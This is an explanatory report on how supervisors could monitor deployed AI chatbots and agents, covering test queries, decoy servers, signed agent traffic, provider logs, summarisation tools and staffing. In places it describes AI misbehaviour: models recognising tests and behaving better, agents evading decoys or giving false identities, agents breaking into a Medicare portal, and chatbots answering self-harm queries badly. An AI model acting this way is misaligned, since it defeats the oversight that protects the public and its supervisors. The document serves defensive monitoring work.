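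The model itself may also recognise a test and behave better than usual. If it recognises a share q of the queries and answers all of those harmlessly, the supervisor needs

n ≈ 3 ÷ (p × (1 − q))

A supervisor testing for a fault that normally occurs once in 10,000 answers needs 30,000 queries. If the model recognises 90% of the queries as tests and avoids the fault on those, the supervisor needs 300,000. If it recognises all of them, the supervisor will never see the fault.

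Supervisors can make their tests harder to recognize by using ordinary customer accounts, testing at different times of day, and including the typing errors and irrelevant details that people normally write. They can't reuse the same questions indefinitely, because the provider may learn them. Drawing each night's questions at random from a large secret collection would help, while keeping the results comparable from night to night.

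### Accounts that imitate a child

Test accounts measure how a product treats a particular kind of user. A supervisor could open 200 accounts for invented 13-year-olds and 200 for invented 30-year-olds and send the same messages from all of them. If 40 of the younger accounts and 42 of the older ones received a sexual reply, the chatbot's protection for minors would evidently not be working.

In 2025 researchers at the Center for Countering Digital Hate posed as 13-year-olds and asked ChatGPT about drugs, eating disorders and self-harm. They then repeated their questions and classified more than half of 1,200 answers as dangerous. Because they chose questions likely to draw dangerous answers, the result doesn't show how often ordinary teenagers receive them.

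Other researchers have used test accounts to study social media. *The DSA's Blind Spot* (2026) compared how TikTok treated simulated minors and adults, with a focus on advertising. The differences were too large to be explained by errors in the automatic labelling of videos. But the study covered only four topics, one location and ten days. The researchers also needed powerful computers to analyse videos in real time, and had to monitor the accounts continuously and keep TikTok from banning them. *Using AI Agents to Automate Black-Box Audits of Personalization Algorithms at Scale* (2026) uses AI agents to operate the accounts instead. The agents play personas based on survey data, and the analysis compares each persona only with itself, so the quirks of the agent's model largely cancel out.

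Simulating users without opening accounts is cheaper. In *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior* (2026), a language model played people with various psychological vulnerabilities in conversations of up to ten turns with nine models. The conversations ran through a programming interface rather than the companies' own apps. An app can add instructions, filters, age checks and a memory of earlier conversations, so the same model may behave differently there. *A Framework for Auditing Chatbots for Dialect-Based Quality-of-Service Harms* (2025) therefore recommends at least a small manual test of the real chatbot to check that a copy tested outside the app behaves similarly.

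Personalisation also limits tests with real accounts. A chatbot that remembers its users may treat a week-old account differently from one with months of intimate conversations, like those Adam Raine's parents found on his phone. A supervisor who wants to see how the chatbot behaves after three months has to keep the account active for that long.

### Decoy servers

Test queries and accounts show how a system treats people who talk to it, but they wouldn't show an agent breaking into another website. A decoy server, or honeypot, can record such an attack because it looks vulnerable enough to attract one. It has no real users, so almost every attempt to break in comes from an attacker, a researcher or a malfunctioning program, and ordinary visitors cause few false alarms.

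*LLM Agent Honeypot* (Reworr and Volkov, 2024) describes decoy servers that distinguish AI agents from other attackers. The researchers ran the decoys at ten internet addresses and gave some of them names that suggested military secrets. The servers displayed a request for any language model reading it to enter a particular command. A simple attack program would ignore the request, while an agent might follow it. A human hacker might also follow it but would need several seconds to read and type, so the researchers looked for replies within about 1.7 seconds.

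In the roughly three months to January 2025, the decoys recorded 8,130,731 attempted attacks, of which eight, or about one in a million, possibly came from AI agents. The attacker in one of the flagged sessions was probably a person, because they often took more than ten seconds between commands. These figures are a poor guide to 2026, when hundreds of OpenAI's agents attacked a single company. The method has also become less reliable, because newer models are better at rejecting instructions hidden in text.

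*Say Shibboleth* (Pasquini, Reworr and colleagues, 2026) avoids this problem by making identification look like part of the job. One of the fake services in the study holds passwords that an attacker would want. To get them, the agent has to state which model it uses and write short texts, such as a record of the change it supposedly wants to make. If the agent doesn't give a usable name, software compares its writing with samples from known models. The researchers identified the right model out of 15 in about 90% of cases. Even when they told agents to give a false name, the writing provided useful evidence.

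The software compares an agent's writing only with that of models in its reference set, so it could mistake a new model for the most similar old one. It also doesn't identify the person or company running the agent. If the model is available only from its developer, a supervisor could ask the developer which customer's agent contacted the decoy at that time, or whether the agent was one of the developer's own.

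Agents can learn to avoid decoys. Pasquini and colleagues cite a hacking agent that recognised 97% of a set of publicly available decoys when its instructions listed typical clues, compared with 19% without the list. A decoy also catches only agents that visit it. The agent that entered the Medicare portal was researching medical spending, so a server with a military name would probably not have attracted it, but a fake statistics site with a badly protected folder might have.

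### Comparing the logs of real servers

Real web servers also record their visitors, and agencies could combine these logs. An analyst with the combined log might have seen OpenAI's agent fail at the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare and then turn to the Medicare portal, if it used the same internet address or sent similar requests. Transluce searched two public archives in much the same way, but months after the events.

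Combined logs would also show which citizens had looked up information about an illness or a benefit. Agencies could reduce this risk by sharing only requests that look like attempted attacks and deleting them after a few weeks. Deletion would limit how far back analysts could search when they learned of a new kind of attack.

### Agents that identify themselves

Combining logs would be easier if every request showed whose agent had sent it. The name a program sends, such as "ChatGPT-User", is easy to fake. *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic* (Meunier and Major, 2026) proposes adding a digital signature. The agent's operator signs each request with a secret key and publishes the matching public key at a web address. The request includes that address, so the website can fetch the public key and check the signature.

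A valid signature proves only that someone with the secret key signed the request, not that the agent is harmless. A dishonest operator can abandon its web address and start again with another. Signing is also voluntary. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops internet standards, adopted the draft for further work in September 2026.

Few agents sign their requests so far. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026) examined 30 prominent agents and found that only OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent did. Seven published a stable name and the internet addresses they use, while six presented themselves as an ordinary Chrome browser. Rijo (2026) reports in *Explaining Web Bot Auth* that Google now signs some of its agent's requests, and that an Amazon service for running agents signs its browser traffic. In *Meta's Muse agent gains a signed ID in a quiet test*, Rijo (2026) reports that Meta began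 signing requests around 12 October, but that a security company that checks such traffic was still seeing relatively few signed requests at the end of the month.

Operators currently have a good reason to disguise their AI agents, because websites are more likely to refuse agents that identify themselves honestly. Chen, Chen and Karray (2026), in *Agent-Targeted Cloaking on the Web*, visited 4,705 popular websites with programs that differed only in the name they gave. Of the sites that admitted a program calling itself Chrome, 21% refused one calling itself ChatGPT-User and 0.5% refused one calling itself Firefox. When programs refused under AI names claimed to be Chrome instead, between 61% and 69% of the refusals disappeared.

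Proof of identity could remove much of this disadvantage. In one test, websites refused a sample of pages to a program that used only the name of Anthropic's page-fetching service. The service itself, which websites can recognise by its internet address, received 77% of those pages. If signatures worked as well, small developers without their own address ranges could benefit too.

If OpenAI had signed everything its test agents sent, the Medicare portal's log could have shown on the first morning that the requests came from OpenAI, though somebody would still have had to notice the break-in. But a signature can get lost if an agent sends its requests through another service, as some of OpenAI's agents did.

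A signature identifies the company but not the customer who gave the agent its task. Rijo (2026), in *Websites pay for nearly all 14 AI agent problems, Cloudflare argues*, describes an additional code for each user, which lets a website block one account without blocking everyone who uses the same agent. This code would distinguish an agent's users roughly as the EU's codes for trading algorithms distinguish a bank's programs. Neither the signature nor the user code helps if the agent runs in the user's own browser. Loosemore (2026), in *Know Your Agent*, warns public services that such an agent may be indistinguishable from the customer.

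### Searching the news and users' posts

Incident databases record what journalists and other outsiders have already noticed. The OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* describes an almost entirely automatic process. A news service processes more than 150,000 articles a day and groups those about the same event. Language models then review about 1,000 AI-related events a day and classify between 10 and 30 of them as incidents or hazards. The program runs daily and covers events from one to four days earlier, so it can alert a supervisor within days of the first article. The AI Incident Database relies more on people, who submit reports for editors to review and group.

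*A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* shows how much the number of incidents found depends on the collection searched. The researchers looked for American cases in which a chatbot had encouraged suicidal thoughts or self-harm, or failed to discourage them. The AI Incident Database had two matching entries for 2024 and 12 for 2025, while the OECD's monitor had eight for 2024 and 77 for 2025. After the researchers removed duplicates and general articles about the problem from the OECD's results, one case remained for 2024 and three for 2025.

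Users' posts can reveal a fault before any newspaper reports it, as they did when ChatGPT began to flatter people excessively. *Scheming in the wild* uses conversations that people have shared online to look for AI systems that deceive their users or ignore instructions. A supervisor could run such a search every day and have a language model pick out posts worth reading. Staff would then have to check that each conversation was real and complete, because a screenshot is easy to fake and may leave out the message in which the user asked for the strange answer. The search could also miss errors that aren't funny or shocking enough for people to post, such as a slightly wrong dose of a common medicine, which the user may not even notice.

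### Why counts need an estimate of use

To separate growing danger from growing use, the researchers who compared the two databases estimated how many conversations about suicide or self-harm Americans had with chatbots. They multiplied the number of weekly users by 0.15%, OpenAI's figure for the share of ChatGPT users who show explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent in a given week. They then used OpenAI's test results to estimate how often the chatbot responded badly.

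| Estimate for the United States | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Conversations about suicide or self-harm | 4 million | 12 million |
| Conversations with a bad response | 2.4 million | 4 million |
| Share with a bad response | 60% | 33% |

The number of bad responses rose by two thirds, but the risk per conversation fell by almost half. The increase still matters, because more people received a harmful response.

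The estimate is rough. After allowing for errors in the inputs, the researchers found only a 59% probability that use had grown while the risk per conversation had fallen. They also applied OpenAI's figures to all chatbots, although its competitors' products may respond better or worse. The most important inputs came from OpenAI, so a supervisor who distrusted the company would have had little other data to use.

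### Private use and downloadable models

Many AI systems aren't open to the public. If a bank uses an agent to sort loan applications, a supervisor can't sign up to use the agent, and testing the public version of the same model won't show how it behaves with the bank's instructions and data. The supervisor could submit invented applications that differ only in the applicant's name, as researchers do with CVs, but that only works for systems that accept outside input. An agent that reconciles the bank's internal accounts could make mistakes for months without leaving a public trace.

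If anyone can download a model, the supervisor can too, and can test it as often as it likes without a provider that could recognise the queries. But other users can retrain their copies to remove the safeguards, and these copies may behave very differently from the one the supervisor tested. Companies that offer a downloadable model as a service may also alter it. Of the 37 suspected changes that Chauvin and colleagues found, 34 affected downloadable models offered this way.

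Someone who runs a model on his own computer doesn't need an account, and no company keeps a record of what he asks. If his agent attacks something online, a decoy server or a website's log can still record the activity. Pasquini and colleagues mention a hacking campaign in which investigators identified a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek because the attacker had accidentally exposed his logs. DeepSeek lets people download its models, so knowing which model was used may not lead investigators to a customer. If the same person uses a model offline to write fraudulent letters and posts them, none of these instruments will register anything until a recipient complains or a newspaper reports the fraud.

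## Which data would have to come from the companies?

An AI agent that works on a bank's internal accounts may leave no public trace. The bank, the AI provider and often a cloud company each hold part of the records of its work. To notice the agent's mistakes early, a supervisor would need access to some of these records before anyone reports an incident.

### What providers already record

Sidhu and colleagues describe how providers automatically check conversations in several stages. During a conversation, fast classifiers (programs that sort text into categories such as "harmless" or "self-harm") check the user's messages and the model's answers. Slower, more thorough classifiers then examine the conversations that the fast ones flagged. Other programs periodically search the logs for problems that the fast classifiers may have missed.

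The periodic search is necessary because some misuse can't be detected from a single conversation. One request for a polite letter written as if from a bank's security department could come from a company training its staff. But if 40 new accounts ask for 3,000 such letters in a week, somebody is probably preparing a fraud.

OpenAI stores monitoring logs for customers who use its models through the API, the interface that connects other companies' software to a model. These logs can contain the customer's prompts, the model's responses and the classifiers' results. If the model was running as an agent, an investigator also needs the commands the agent ran, the websites it contacted and what they returned. Users also report problems by clicking a thumbs-down button or describing a bug, and these reports can point to errors that no classifier was built to detect.

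Records of versions and updates get less attention. If a medical chatbot starts recommending double doses, an investigator has to find out whether the provider changed the model, its instructions or a filter just before. Some of OpenAI's model names include a date, such as "gpt-5.5-2026-04-23", but the date helps identify the version only if the log contains the full name.

Outsiders know little about how thoroughly providers do all this. Sidhu and colleagues compared the published safety policies of 11 developers. Six explicitly described how they monitor their models' output, and the other five were vague. Only Microsoft and NVIDIA described a way of tracing AI output or monitoring applications further down the supply chain. The published policies may not cover everything the companies do.

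### What customers and cloud companies see

Much of the harm happens after a model's output leaves the provider's computers. If a benefits office's AI agent deletes a record as a duplicate, the provider's log may contain the command, but only the office can find out whether somebody missed a payment as a result.

A cloud company knows who rented a computer, how heavily they used it and which internet addresses it contacted, but usually not what the software was doing. If the customer runs a downloadable model, the cloud company's records may be the only ones besides the customer's own.

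Practitioners at NIST's workshops told Rao and colleagues that they had trouble combining logs from many separate computers. Rao and colleagues also found in the literature that developers often don't know how people use their models unless customers monitor this and tell them. Privacy law and promises to business customers can prevent companies from sharing logs. Some employees use their private AI accounts for work, and then even the employer has no record.

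A supervisor with legal access to all the logs would still have to match their entries. If the provider records a task as A17 and the benefits office records it as 9302, nobody can connect the command with the missed payment. Both would need to record a common number, much as the audit trail for American share trading links the different numbers that brokers give the same order.

### Six kinds of monitoring

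Rao and colleagues drew on the workshops, which included about 200 outside experts, and on 87 papers to divide monitoring into six categories. The examples in the table apply these categories to a chatbot that answers questions about benefits.

| Category | What it checks | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Functionality | Whether the system still works as intended | Share of answers that match the benefit rules |
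| Operational | Whether the service is reliable | Outages and slow responses |
| Human factors | How people and the system interact | How often people act on a wrong answer |
| Security | Attacks and misuse | Attempts to obtain other claimants' data |
| Compliance | Whether the system follows laws and rules | Whether users learn that they are talking to a machine |
| Large-scale impacts | Wider effects on people | Whether fewer eligible people claim a payment |

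The provider could measure outages by itself. It would need the office's records to find out how often people act on a wrong answer, and a fall in claims might show only in national statistics. A supervisor that collected data only from providers would therefore learn most about the failures that providers can see.

Workshop participants named many gaps, including a lack of standards for what to measure and of reliable sets of correct answers. Without correct answers to compare against, a program can count how often a chatbot mentions a medicine but can't check whether the dose is right, and paying a pharmacist to check each answer is expensive. Participants also said that companies often have no baseline or limit that would trigger a correction, and some thought that companies were making too little use of the telemetry they already had.

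Monitoring also takes computing power and scarce experts, and a company that shares unfavourable findings may help its competitors or people who want to sue it. Voluntary sharing is therefore unlikely to give a supervisor a representative picture.

### Four ways to give a supervisor access

Stein, Bernardi and Dunlop argue in *Position* that governments should combine data on how companies build models into products, how people use the products, and what incidents and effects follow. A supervisor could receive this data in very different forms, and the table compares four of them for the medical chatbot that begins to recommend double doses after an update.

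| Form of access | What it would show | How soon | What it exposes about users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continuous feed of raw records | The conversations with wrong doses | Minutes | Everything they write |
| Regular totals | More alerts about medicines, if a classifier recognises the error | About a day | Little, if the groups are large |
| Automatic notice | That alerts have crossed a limit | Minutes | A category and a severity |
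| Standard queries on the company's machines | Share of wrong doses before and after the update | Hours, or weeks for a new question | Totals, though software reads the conversations |

With a raw feed, the supervisor could search for a fault that nobody had anticipated and look back to see when it started. The volume would be manageable, since a billion conversations a day at 10 kilobytes each come to 10 terabytes, which would fit on a few hard disks. But a government office would hold a copy of what millions of people have told a chatbot about their illnesses, marriages and politics. Replacing names with codes would help less than it does for share trades, because the text itself often reveals who wrote it.

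Regular totals would be much less intrusive. Every night, the provider could send the supervisor the number of conversations and alerts for each product, version and subject, so the supervisor would no longer have to estimate how much people use a chatbot. But totals cover only categories defined in advance. For example, if no classifier checks doses, the number of alerts would not rise even if a chatbot's advice led to children receiving too much medicine.

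Software sends an automatic notice as soon as a count crosses a limit, so no employee has to decide whether the event is serious, as they would with an incident report. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) describes a similar system that the company built for its own use. Programs look for dangerous patterns in a customer's stored conversations. The customer gets the full alert, while OpenAI's staff see only its category and severity unless the customer chooses to share more. A supervisor could also receive the category and severity.

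Such notices could also cover alerts that nobody has acted on, like those described in the lawsuit by Adam Raine's parents. If providers had been required to report how many accounts had more than 100 self-harm flags and no human review, a supervisor could have noticed the problem without learning any teenager's name.

Standard queries would work like the FDA's Sentinel system, with AI providers in place of insurers and hospitals. Of the four, this is the only one that would let regulators get answers to new questions without providers handing over the conversations. But it is slower when the question is new, because somebody has to write the program, test it and check that the results don't identify anyone.

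The supervisor would need more than one form of data from the companies. They could routinely send daily totals and automatic notices, and the supervisor could send a query when these showed something odd. It would then need raw records only for the few conversations or agent runs it had a specific reason to investigate.

### Summaries of conversations nobody reads

Totals need categories, but a supervisor can't list every possible problem in advance. Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024), in *Clio*, describe a system that forms categories from the conversations themselves. Anthropic developed it for conversations with its Claude models and now calls it Anthropic Insights. It works in five steps:

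1. A language model answers a question about each conversation, such as what the user wanted, and leaves out private details.
2. Software groups similar answers.
3. It discards groups with too few conversations or too few accounts.
4. A model writes a title and a short summary of each remaining group.
5. Another check removes groups whose summaries contain private information.

An analyst might see that 3,000 conversations were about doses of children's painkillers, but not who took part in them. In a test with 19,476 invented conversations, the system put 94% into the right broad category, compared with 5% for random guessing. The test measured how well the system recognises subjects, so it doesn't show how often it would recognise a wrong dose. An audit of results from 5,000 real conversations found no group of conversations that revealed private information.

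Tamkin and colleagues estimate that the method costs $48.81 per 100,000 conversations. At that rate, a daily sample of a million conversations would cost about $490, and a billion would cost about $490,000. Anthropic has already used the method to find and ban a network of automated accounts producing spam for search engines, which was misuse that could not be seen in single conversations.

The privacy protection has limits. In *CLIOPATRA*, Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz (2026) recovered medical details from up to 65% of invented patients' conversations in a local copy of the system. The share was only 2% when Claude models summarised 100,000 conversations.

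In 2026 Anthropic let three outside research teams, from Stanford, Oxford and METR, put their own questions to this system. This is the closest existing case to a supervisor's queries. Each team studied about 250,000 conversations but saw only the groups and their sizes, not the conversations themselves. Privacy experts at Imperial College London then spent two weeks trying to identify users from the results and failed, according to Anthropic's *Appendix to "Enabling independent research on how people use Claude"* (2026).

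The partnerships began in February and Anthropic published the data in August. The company found the work slow and costly, partly because its staff reviewed every written summary before release. For each team, they altered or removed between 1.8% and 3.3% of the groups, mostly where a summary explained how users had got around safeguards. They also withheld all answers to one of Oxford's questions because its wording had probably produced misleading results.

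Wording can also mislead a supervisor. If a query asks what went wrong in each conversation, the model will name something even when nothing did, so Anthropic advises researchers to allow the answer "nothing notable". Anthropic's instructions also encourage the model to describe harmful behaviour clearly, which may make a group of conversations sound worse than it is. These errors are hard to catch because nobody can read the conversations behind a summary.

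A supervisor would need stronger rights to data than the researchers had. Anthropic made the final decision about what to share, and the studies left out its business and API customers, so the data would not have included a bank's agent.

### A million false alarms for 100 real cases

Summaries suit common problems. To find rare ones, a classifier has to check every conversation, and even a very accurate classifier will then raise a huge number of false alarms.

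Suppose people have a billion conversations with chatbots in a day, and one in ten million is a serious case. That makes 100 serious cases. A classifier catches all of them but also wrongly flags 0.1% of the harmless conversations:

false alarms = 999,999,900 × 0.001 ≈ 1,000,000

Only one alert in 10,000 is real, although the classifier correctly classifies 99.9% of harmless conversations. If a person needs two minutes to check an alert, checking one day's alerts takes about 33,000 hours, which would require more than 4,000 people working eight-hour shifts.

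The general formula is

share of alerts that are real = (p × s) ÷ (p × s + (1 − p) × f)

where p is the share of conversations that are serious cases, s the share of those that the classifier catches, and f the share of harmless conversations that it wrongly flags. For half the alerts to be real, f would have to fall to about one in ten million. The classifier would need to make 10,000 times fewer mistakes.

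A second check is easier to achieve because it has to examine only the million alerts, so the provider can use a slower and better model. The table assumes that this model recognises 90 of the 100 serious cases. The number of remaining false alarms depends on whether it makes the same mistakes as the first model.

| Method | False alarms per day | Serious cases found |
|---|---|---|
| One classifier | 1,000,000 | 100 |
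| Second check that wrongly confirms 0.1% | 1,000 | 90 |
| Second check that wrongly confirms 10% | 100,000 | 90 |

Twenty-three people could handle 1,090 alerts at ten minutes each. But if the first classifier misclassifies a crime novel, the second may well do the same, so the last row is probably more realistic than the middle one.

The supervisor could also look for accounts with several alerts. If 100 million accounts each have ten conversations a day, and false alarms occur independently, only about 12 accounts will have three or more false alarms that day. The real number would be much higher, since a crime novelist may trigger the classifier every time. The method also misses anyone who has only one dangerous conversation.

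Random sampling is poor at finding rare cases. A sample of a million conversations would have only about a 10% chance of containing any of the 100 serious cases. Sampling works better for common faults. If a chatbot gives a wrong dose in one of every 1,000 answers about medicines, a sample of 100,000 such answers will contain about 100 wrong doses. Reading a sample of a few hundred alerts is also a quick way to check whether the false-alarm rate has changed.

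Alert counts can reveal an outbreak without anyone reading the alerts, if the groups counted are small enough. Suppose a faulty update raises the number of serious cases from 100 to 1,000 a day, among a million false alarms. The 900 additional alerts would not be noticeable in the total, which can easily vary by 1,000 from day to day by chance. But if the alerts are divided by product, version and subject into 10,000 groups, each group averages 100 alerts, and chance typically moves its count by about 10. If the additional cases all come from the updated product and concern one subject, that group's count rises from 100 to 1,000.

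The provider could send an automatic notice whenever a group of this size passed 150. Chance alone would almost never trigger it, though news stories and school holidays would. But if the additional cases were spread evenly over all the groups, each group would gain less than one alert every ten days, and the increase would not be visible in the totals.

### Thirty days of logs

A search can find an old incident only if the records still exist. OpenAI states a retention period for its API, Anthropic's *Covered Models* states one for its strongest models, and Anthropic states retention periods for flagged chats and feedback.

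| Records | How long the company keeps them |
|---|---|
| OpenAI's monitoring logs for the API | Up to 30 days by default |
| Conversations with Anthropic's strongest models | At least 30 days, then automatic deletion |
| Conversations that Anthropic's software flags as violations | Up to 2 years |
| Classifier scores for flagged conversations | Up to 7 years |
| Feedback that users send to Anthropic | 5 years |

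Both companies can keep records longer, for example when the law requires it. But the records they keep for years are mainly of problems that a classifier or a user has already noticed. If a classifier misses a dangerous conversation, the text may be gone a month later.

A 30-day retention period for logs would have been too short in the Medicare case. The agent's log would have been gone by 19 July, the day before OpenAI linked its agents to the Hugging Face attack and had a reason to search its older records.

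Many business customers ask providers to keep nothing. Anthropic began requiring 30-day storage for its strongest models in June 2026. It called this "essential to detect and prevent sophisticated attacks that span multiple requests" in a risk report quoted in Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026). It also expected the rule to be unpopular and a risk to its business. OpenAI instead announced a system in which customers keep the conversations and OpenAI sees only limited alerts.

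Anthropic moved in the same direction in September with *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers*, which describes an option for business customers to store the logs in their own cloud accounts. Anthropic's software would search a moving window of recent traffic and alert the customer. Until this option is ready, eligible customers can use some of the strongest models without having their conversations stored.

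These arrangements keep a bank's secrets from the AI provider, but they also leave the logs spread across thousands of customers. A supervisor would need the right to demand the logs from those customers, because power over providers alone wouldn't be enough. If the same faulty model causes one alert at each of 40 banks, each bank may fail to recognise its alert as part of a wider problem. Someone has to count all 40 to see the pattern, which OpenAI could do from the categories it receives.

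A storage rule could, for example, have providers delete the text of conversations after 30 days but keep the time, the model version, the tools used and the classifier's result for two years. Once the text was deleted, a supervisor could still see when a fault began and how many people it affected, but not what the model had told them.

### How a supervisor can check for gaps

A participant in NIST's workshops asked how anyone could trust companies' internal compliance monitoring when compliance so often fails. A data feed raises the same doubt, because a company could deliberately leave records out or its engineers could forget to connect a new product.

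Numbering every conversation would reveal accidental gaps. If the supervisor receives numbers 1 to 5,000 and 5,002 to 9,000, one record is missing. A dishonest company could still hide conversations by numbering only the ones it wanted to report. The supervisor should compare the feed with a record that the company keeps for another purpose, such as its bills. If a company charges customers for 500 billion tokens in a day and the feed accounts for only 460 billion, 8% is missing. For free products, the supervisor could compare the feed with a cloud provider's record of how much computing the company used.

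The supervisor can also have its own conversations with the product and check whether they appear in the feed. If 1% of all conversations are missing at random, there is a 95% chance that at least one of 300 test conversations will be missing. Some of the tests have to look dangerous, because a company that hides only embarrassing conversations would still send all the harmless ones.

Inspectors can also use test conversations to check totals. An inspector could hold 500 conversations that should trigger a self-harm alert, then check whether the provider's total includes them. If only 430 appear, the classifier missed the other 70 or somebody removed them. This is also one of the few ways to measure how many serious cases a classifier misses, since a random sample of ordinary conversations would contain hardly any.

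Software can make later changes visible by calculating a short code from each record and the code before it. Changing one old record would then change every later code. If the company sends the supervisor the latest code each evening, it can't rewrite last month's log without being detected. The codes don't prove that the company entered every event, so the supervisor would still need the bills and the test conversations.

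### Agents that the company runs for itself

A complete feed of customers' conversations would not have included the Medicare break-in or the attack on Hugging Face, because OpenAI was running those agents itself. Much of the work on monitoring also leaves out companies' internal use of AI. Sidhu and colleagues discuss monitoring only for systems already in use. They summarise the policies of 11 developers but mention automated detection for internal use at only one, a small developer called Magic, though other companies have such systems too.

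Internal tests raise fewer privacy concerns than customers' conversations because the tasks usually come from employees or other programs. Companies would probably object mainly that sharing the logs would reveal trade secrets, such as the abilities of an unreleased model.

A supervisor could avoid collecting most of these secrets by asking for a log of agents' requests to outside computers. Each entry would need only the time, the address, a code for the model version, and whether the other computer refused the request. Ten billion entries of 200 bytes each would take up two terabytes, about 1/25,000 of the 50 petabytes that OpenAI has been searching.

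Many entries would be ordinary visits to public websites. But software could pick out agents that kept sending requests to a government site after being refused, or that tried a second site after failing at the first, as the Medicare agent did. The list wouldn't show what an agent did once it got in, so the supervisor would have to demand the full log of that run.

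## Who should run the monitoring, and what would it require in staff, money and law?

Daily totals, automatic notices and test queries help only if somebody looks at them in time. OpenAI's email about the Medicare break-in went unread for a day and a half. A government could assign the monitoring to the AI supervisor, a laboratory shared by several regulators, an industry-funded body, or outside researchers. It could also leave the monitoring to the companies and try to get better reports from them.

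### The supervisor's own staff

A supervisor that does its own monitoring can act on an alert by demanding the logs or restricting the product, without first persuading another organisation. The EU's AI Office has had these powers since August 2026, but it has had trouble hiring. In autumn 2025, Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office* found job advertisements offering $55,000 to $120,000, while technical staff at top AI companies could easily earn seven figures. Applicants also had to be EU citizens, wait several months for a decision, and compete in a process that tries to balance 27 nationalities.

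The UK AI Security Institute had about 250 employees in August 2025, about 90 of them in technical roles. It can pay more than the usual civil service rates and hire people of nearly any nationality. Its salaries are still lower than in the private sector, but *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) credits it with bringing top technical talent into government. The AI Office's hiring rules may therefore be as much of an obstacle to recruitment as its pay.

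The British institute has staff but no legal power to access models. In September 2026 the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep new models from the institute until American agencies had reviewed them. The White House wanted to make sure American systems were secure first, according to a Reuters story in Deccan Chronicle, *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026). The institute regained access after 17 days, when the US government reversed its position. Within the previous month, Anthropic had already declined to submit another model, according to Kelly's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (2026).

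Estimates of the staff a supervisor needs are much higher than current numbers. Axel Voss, a member of the European Parliament, wanted at least 200 people in the AI Office's compliance and safety units. *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) reports that the think tank Pour Demain recommends at least 160 people to supervise general-purpose models by 2030. These people would also read documents, run evaluations and prepare fines, so a unit that only handles alerts could be smaller.

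### A laboratory for several regulators

A financial supervisor, a privacy authority and a media regulator may all have to investigate the same chatbot. If each hires three engineers, none has a team that can build a good test. In 2020, France created the Pôle d'Expertise de la Régulation Numérique (PEReN) to pool this expertise. PEReN answers to the ministers for the economy, communication and digital affairs, and works for all ministries and independent regulators. Its *Rapport d’activité 2023* describes a team of data scientists and developers with doctorates or engineering degrees, who analyse data, source code and algorithms.

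According to ActuIA (2022), PEReN had about 60 projects on its 2022 programme, and its director said it had "modest means". A decree by the French government (2025) sets out how PEReN may collect data automatically from digital services for its experiments.

The EU has had a similar body, the European Centre for Algorithmic Transparency (ECAT), since April 2023. The Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's in-house science service, hosts it. ECAT helps the Commission enforce the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, against the largest platforms and search engines. Its research is moving closer to AI. The centre's *ECAT Research Workshop 2026* (2026) announced a meeting in Seville that November on how generative AI changes platforms and their risks.

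Both bodies show that regulators can share scarce specialists, but their published tasks are analysis and research. A laboratory with 60 projects has to plan its year in advance, and an alert about a medical chatbot on a Saturday night would compete with work promised to other regulators. The laboratory also can't give orders to the company behind the chatbot. A shared laboratory therefore seems better suited to building the test queries, invented users and decoy servers than to monitoring the results.

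### A body that the industry pays for

FINRA, a private body supervised by the SEC, already monitors the American stock market. An AI equivalent could pay engineers more than a ministry can, and it would not lose a third of its staff to a new government's cost-cutting, as CISA did. *The Law of Stop* (2026) cites a proposal that goes further by requiring companies to hire a licensed private regulator, which would have to achieve results set by the government.

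But a private regulator that has to win customers has a reason to be lenient, so the state would have to assign companies to regulators or license only one. AI also has far fewer large companies than the securities industry. FINRA oversees 3,200 firms, so it can anger one of them without much risk. If four developers supplied most of an AI body's income, each could seriously harm the body by paying late or challenging the fees in court.

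Funding a supervisor through gifts from AI companies would be worse than funding it through fees. EconoTimes' *UK Directs £415 Million in Listed AI Funding to Security Programs* (2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic will provide up to £200 million in resources for a new British biosecurity laboratory. That laboratory doesn't supervise the two companies, but if a supervisor depended on donated computing, its staff would know that investigating a donor could end the donation. A compulsory levy at a rate set by law avoids this problem.

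### Researchers with a right to data

Outside researchers have found things that governments missed, such as the agents' requests to American and Canadian government websites. They can also ask questions that embarrass the supervisor. The Digital Services Act gives approved researchers a right to data from very large platforms, and a similar right for AI would stop companies from deciding alone which studies take place. American state law is far from granting such a right. *The RAISE Act Still Lacks A Meaningful Third-Party Assessment Regime* objects that New York's law leaves the use of outside assessors almost entirely to the developers.

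University researchers cannot be expected to be on call overnight. They also choose subjects they can publish, and a check that finds nothing for 300 nights in a row is not publishable. Their access would be most useful for finding new kinds of failure and for testing whether the supervisor's own instruments work.

### Better reports instead of monitoring

The case for relying on reports is that they are cheap and don't require the state to receive any data about ordinary users. New York's RAISE Act creates an office called DIGIT, which will sit inside the state's financial regulator, according to Davis Polk. DIGIT will receive the companies' reports and can set new transparency rules, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2026). Members of the public can report incidents too, as IRMI's *The New York Responsible Artificial Intelligence Safety and Education (RAISE)* explains, and large developers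 must normally summarise the catastrophic risks of using their own models internally every three months.

Under the RAISE Act, the 72 hours for reporting a critical safety incident start when the developer has determined that one occurred, according to the governor's memo, quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). This weakens the deadline, because a developer that takes six weeks to decide can still report on time.

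In *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models*, a memo from the Citizens and Technology Lab at Cornell University, Matias and Zhang (2026) object that the law selects models by the resources used to train them. An agent running on a small model can still do damage if it has a company's passwords and nobody watches it. They want the law to consider how independently a system acts, where people use it and which tools it has.

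Matias and Zhang also point out that the developer of a downloadable model can't see what happens on other people's computers. In June 2026, researchers at the University of Toronto demonstrated a computer worm, a program that spreads by itself, which ran on such models and changed its strategy from one device to the next. If a worm like this were released, no developer's report would cover it. Matias and Zhang therefore want reports from the whole supply chain, including the companies that build and operate agents.

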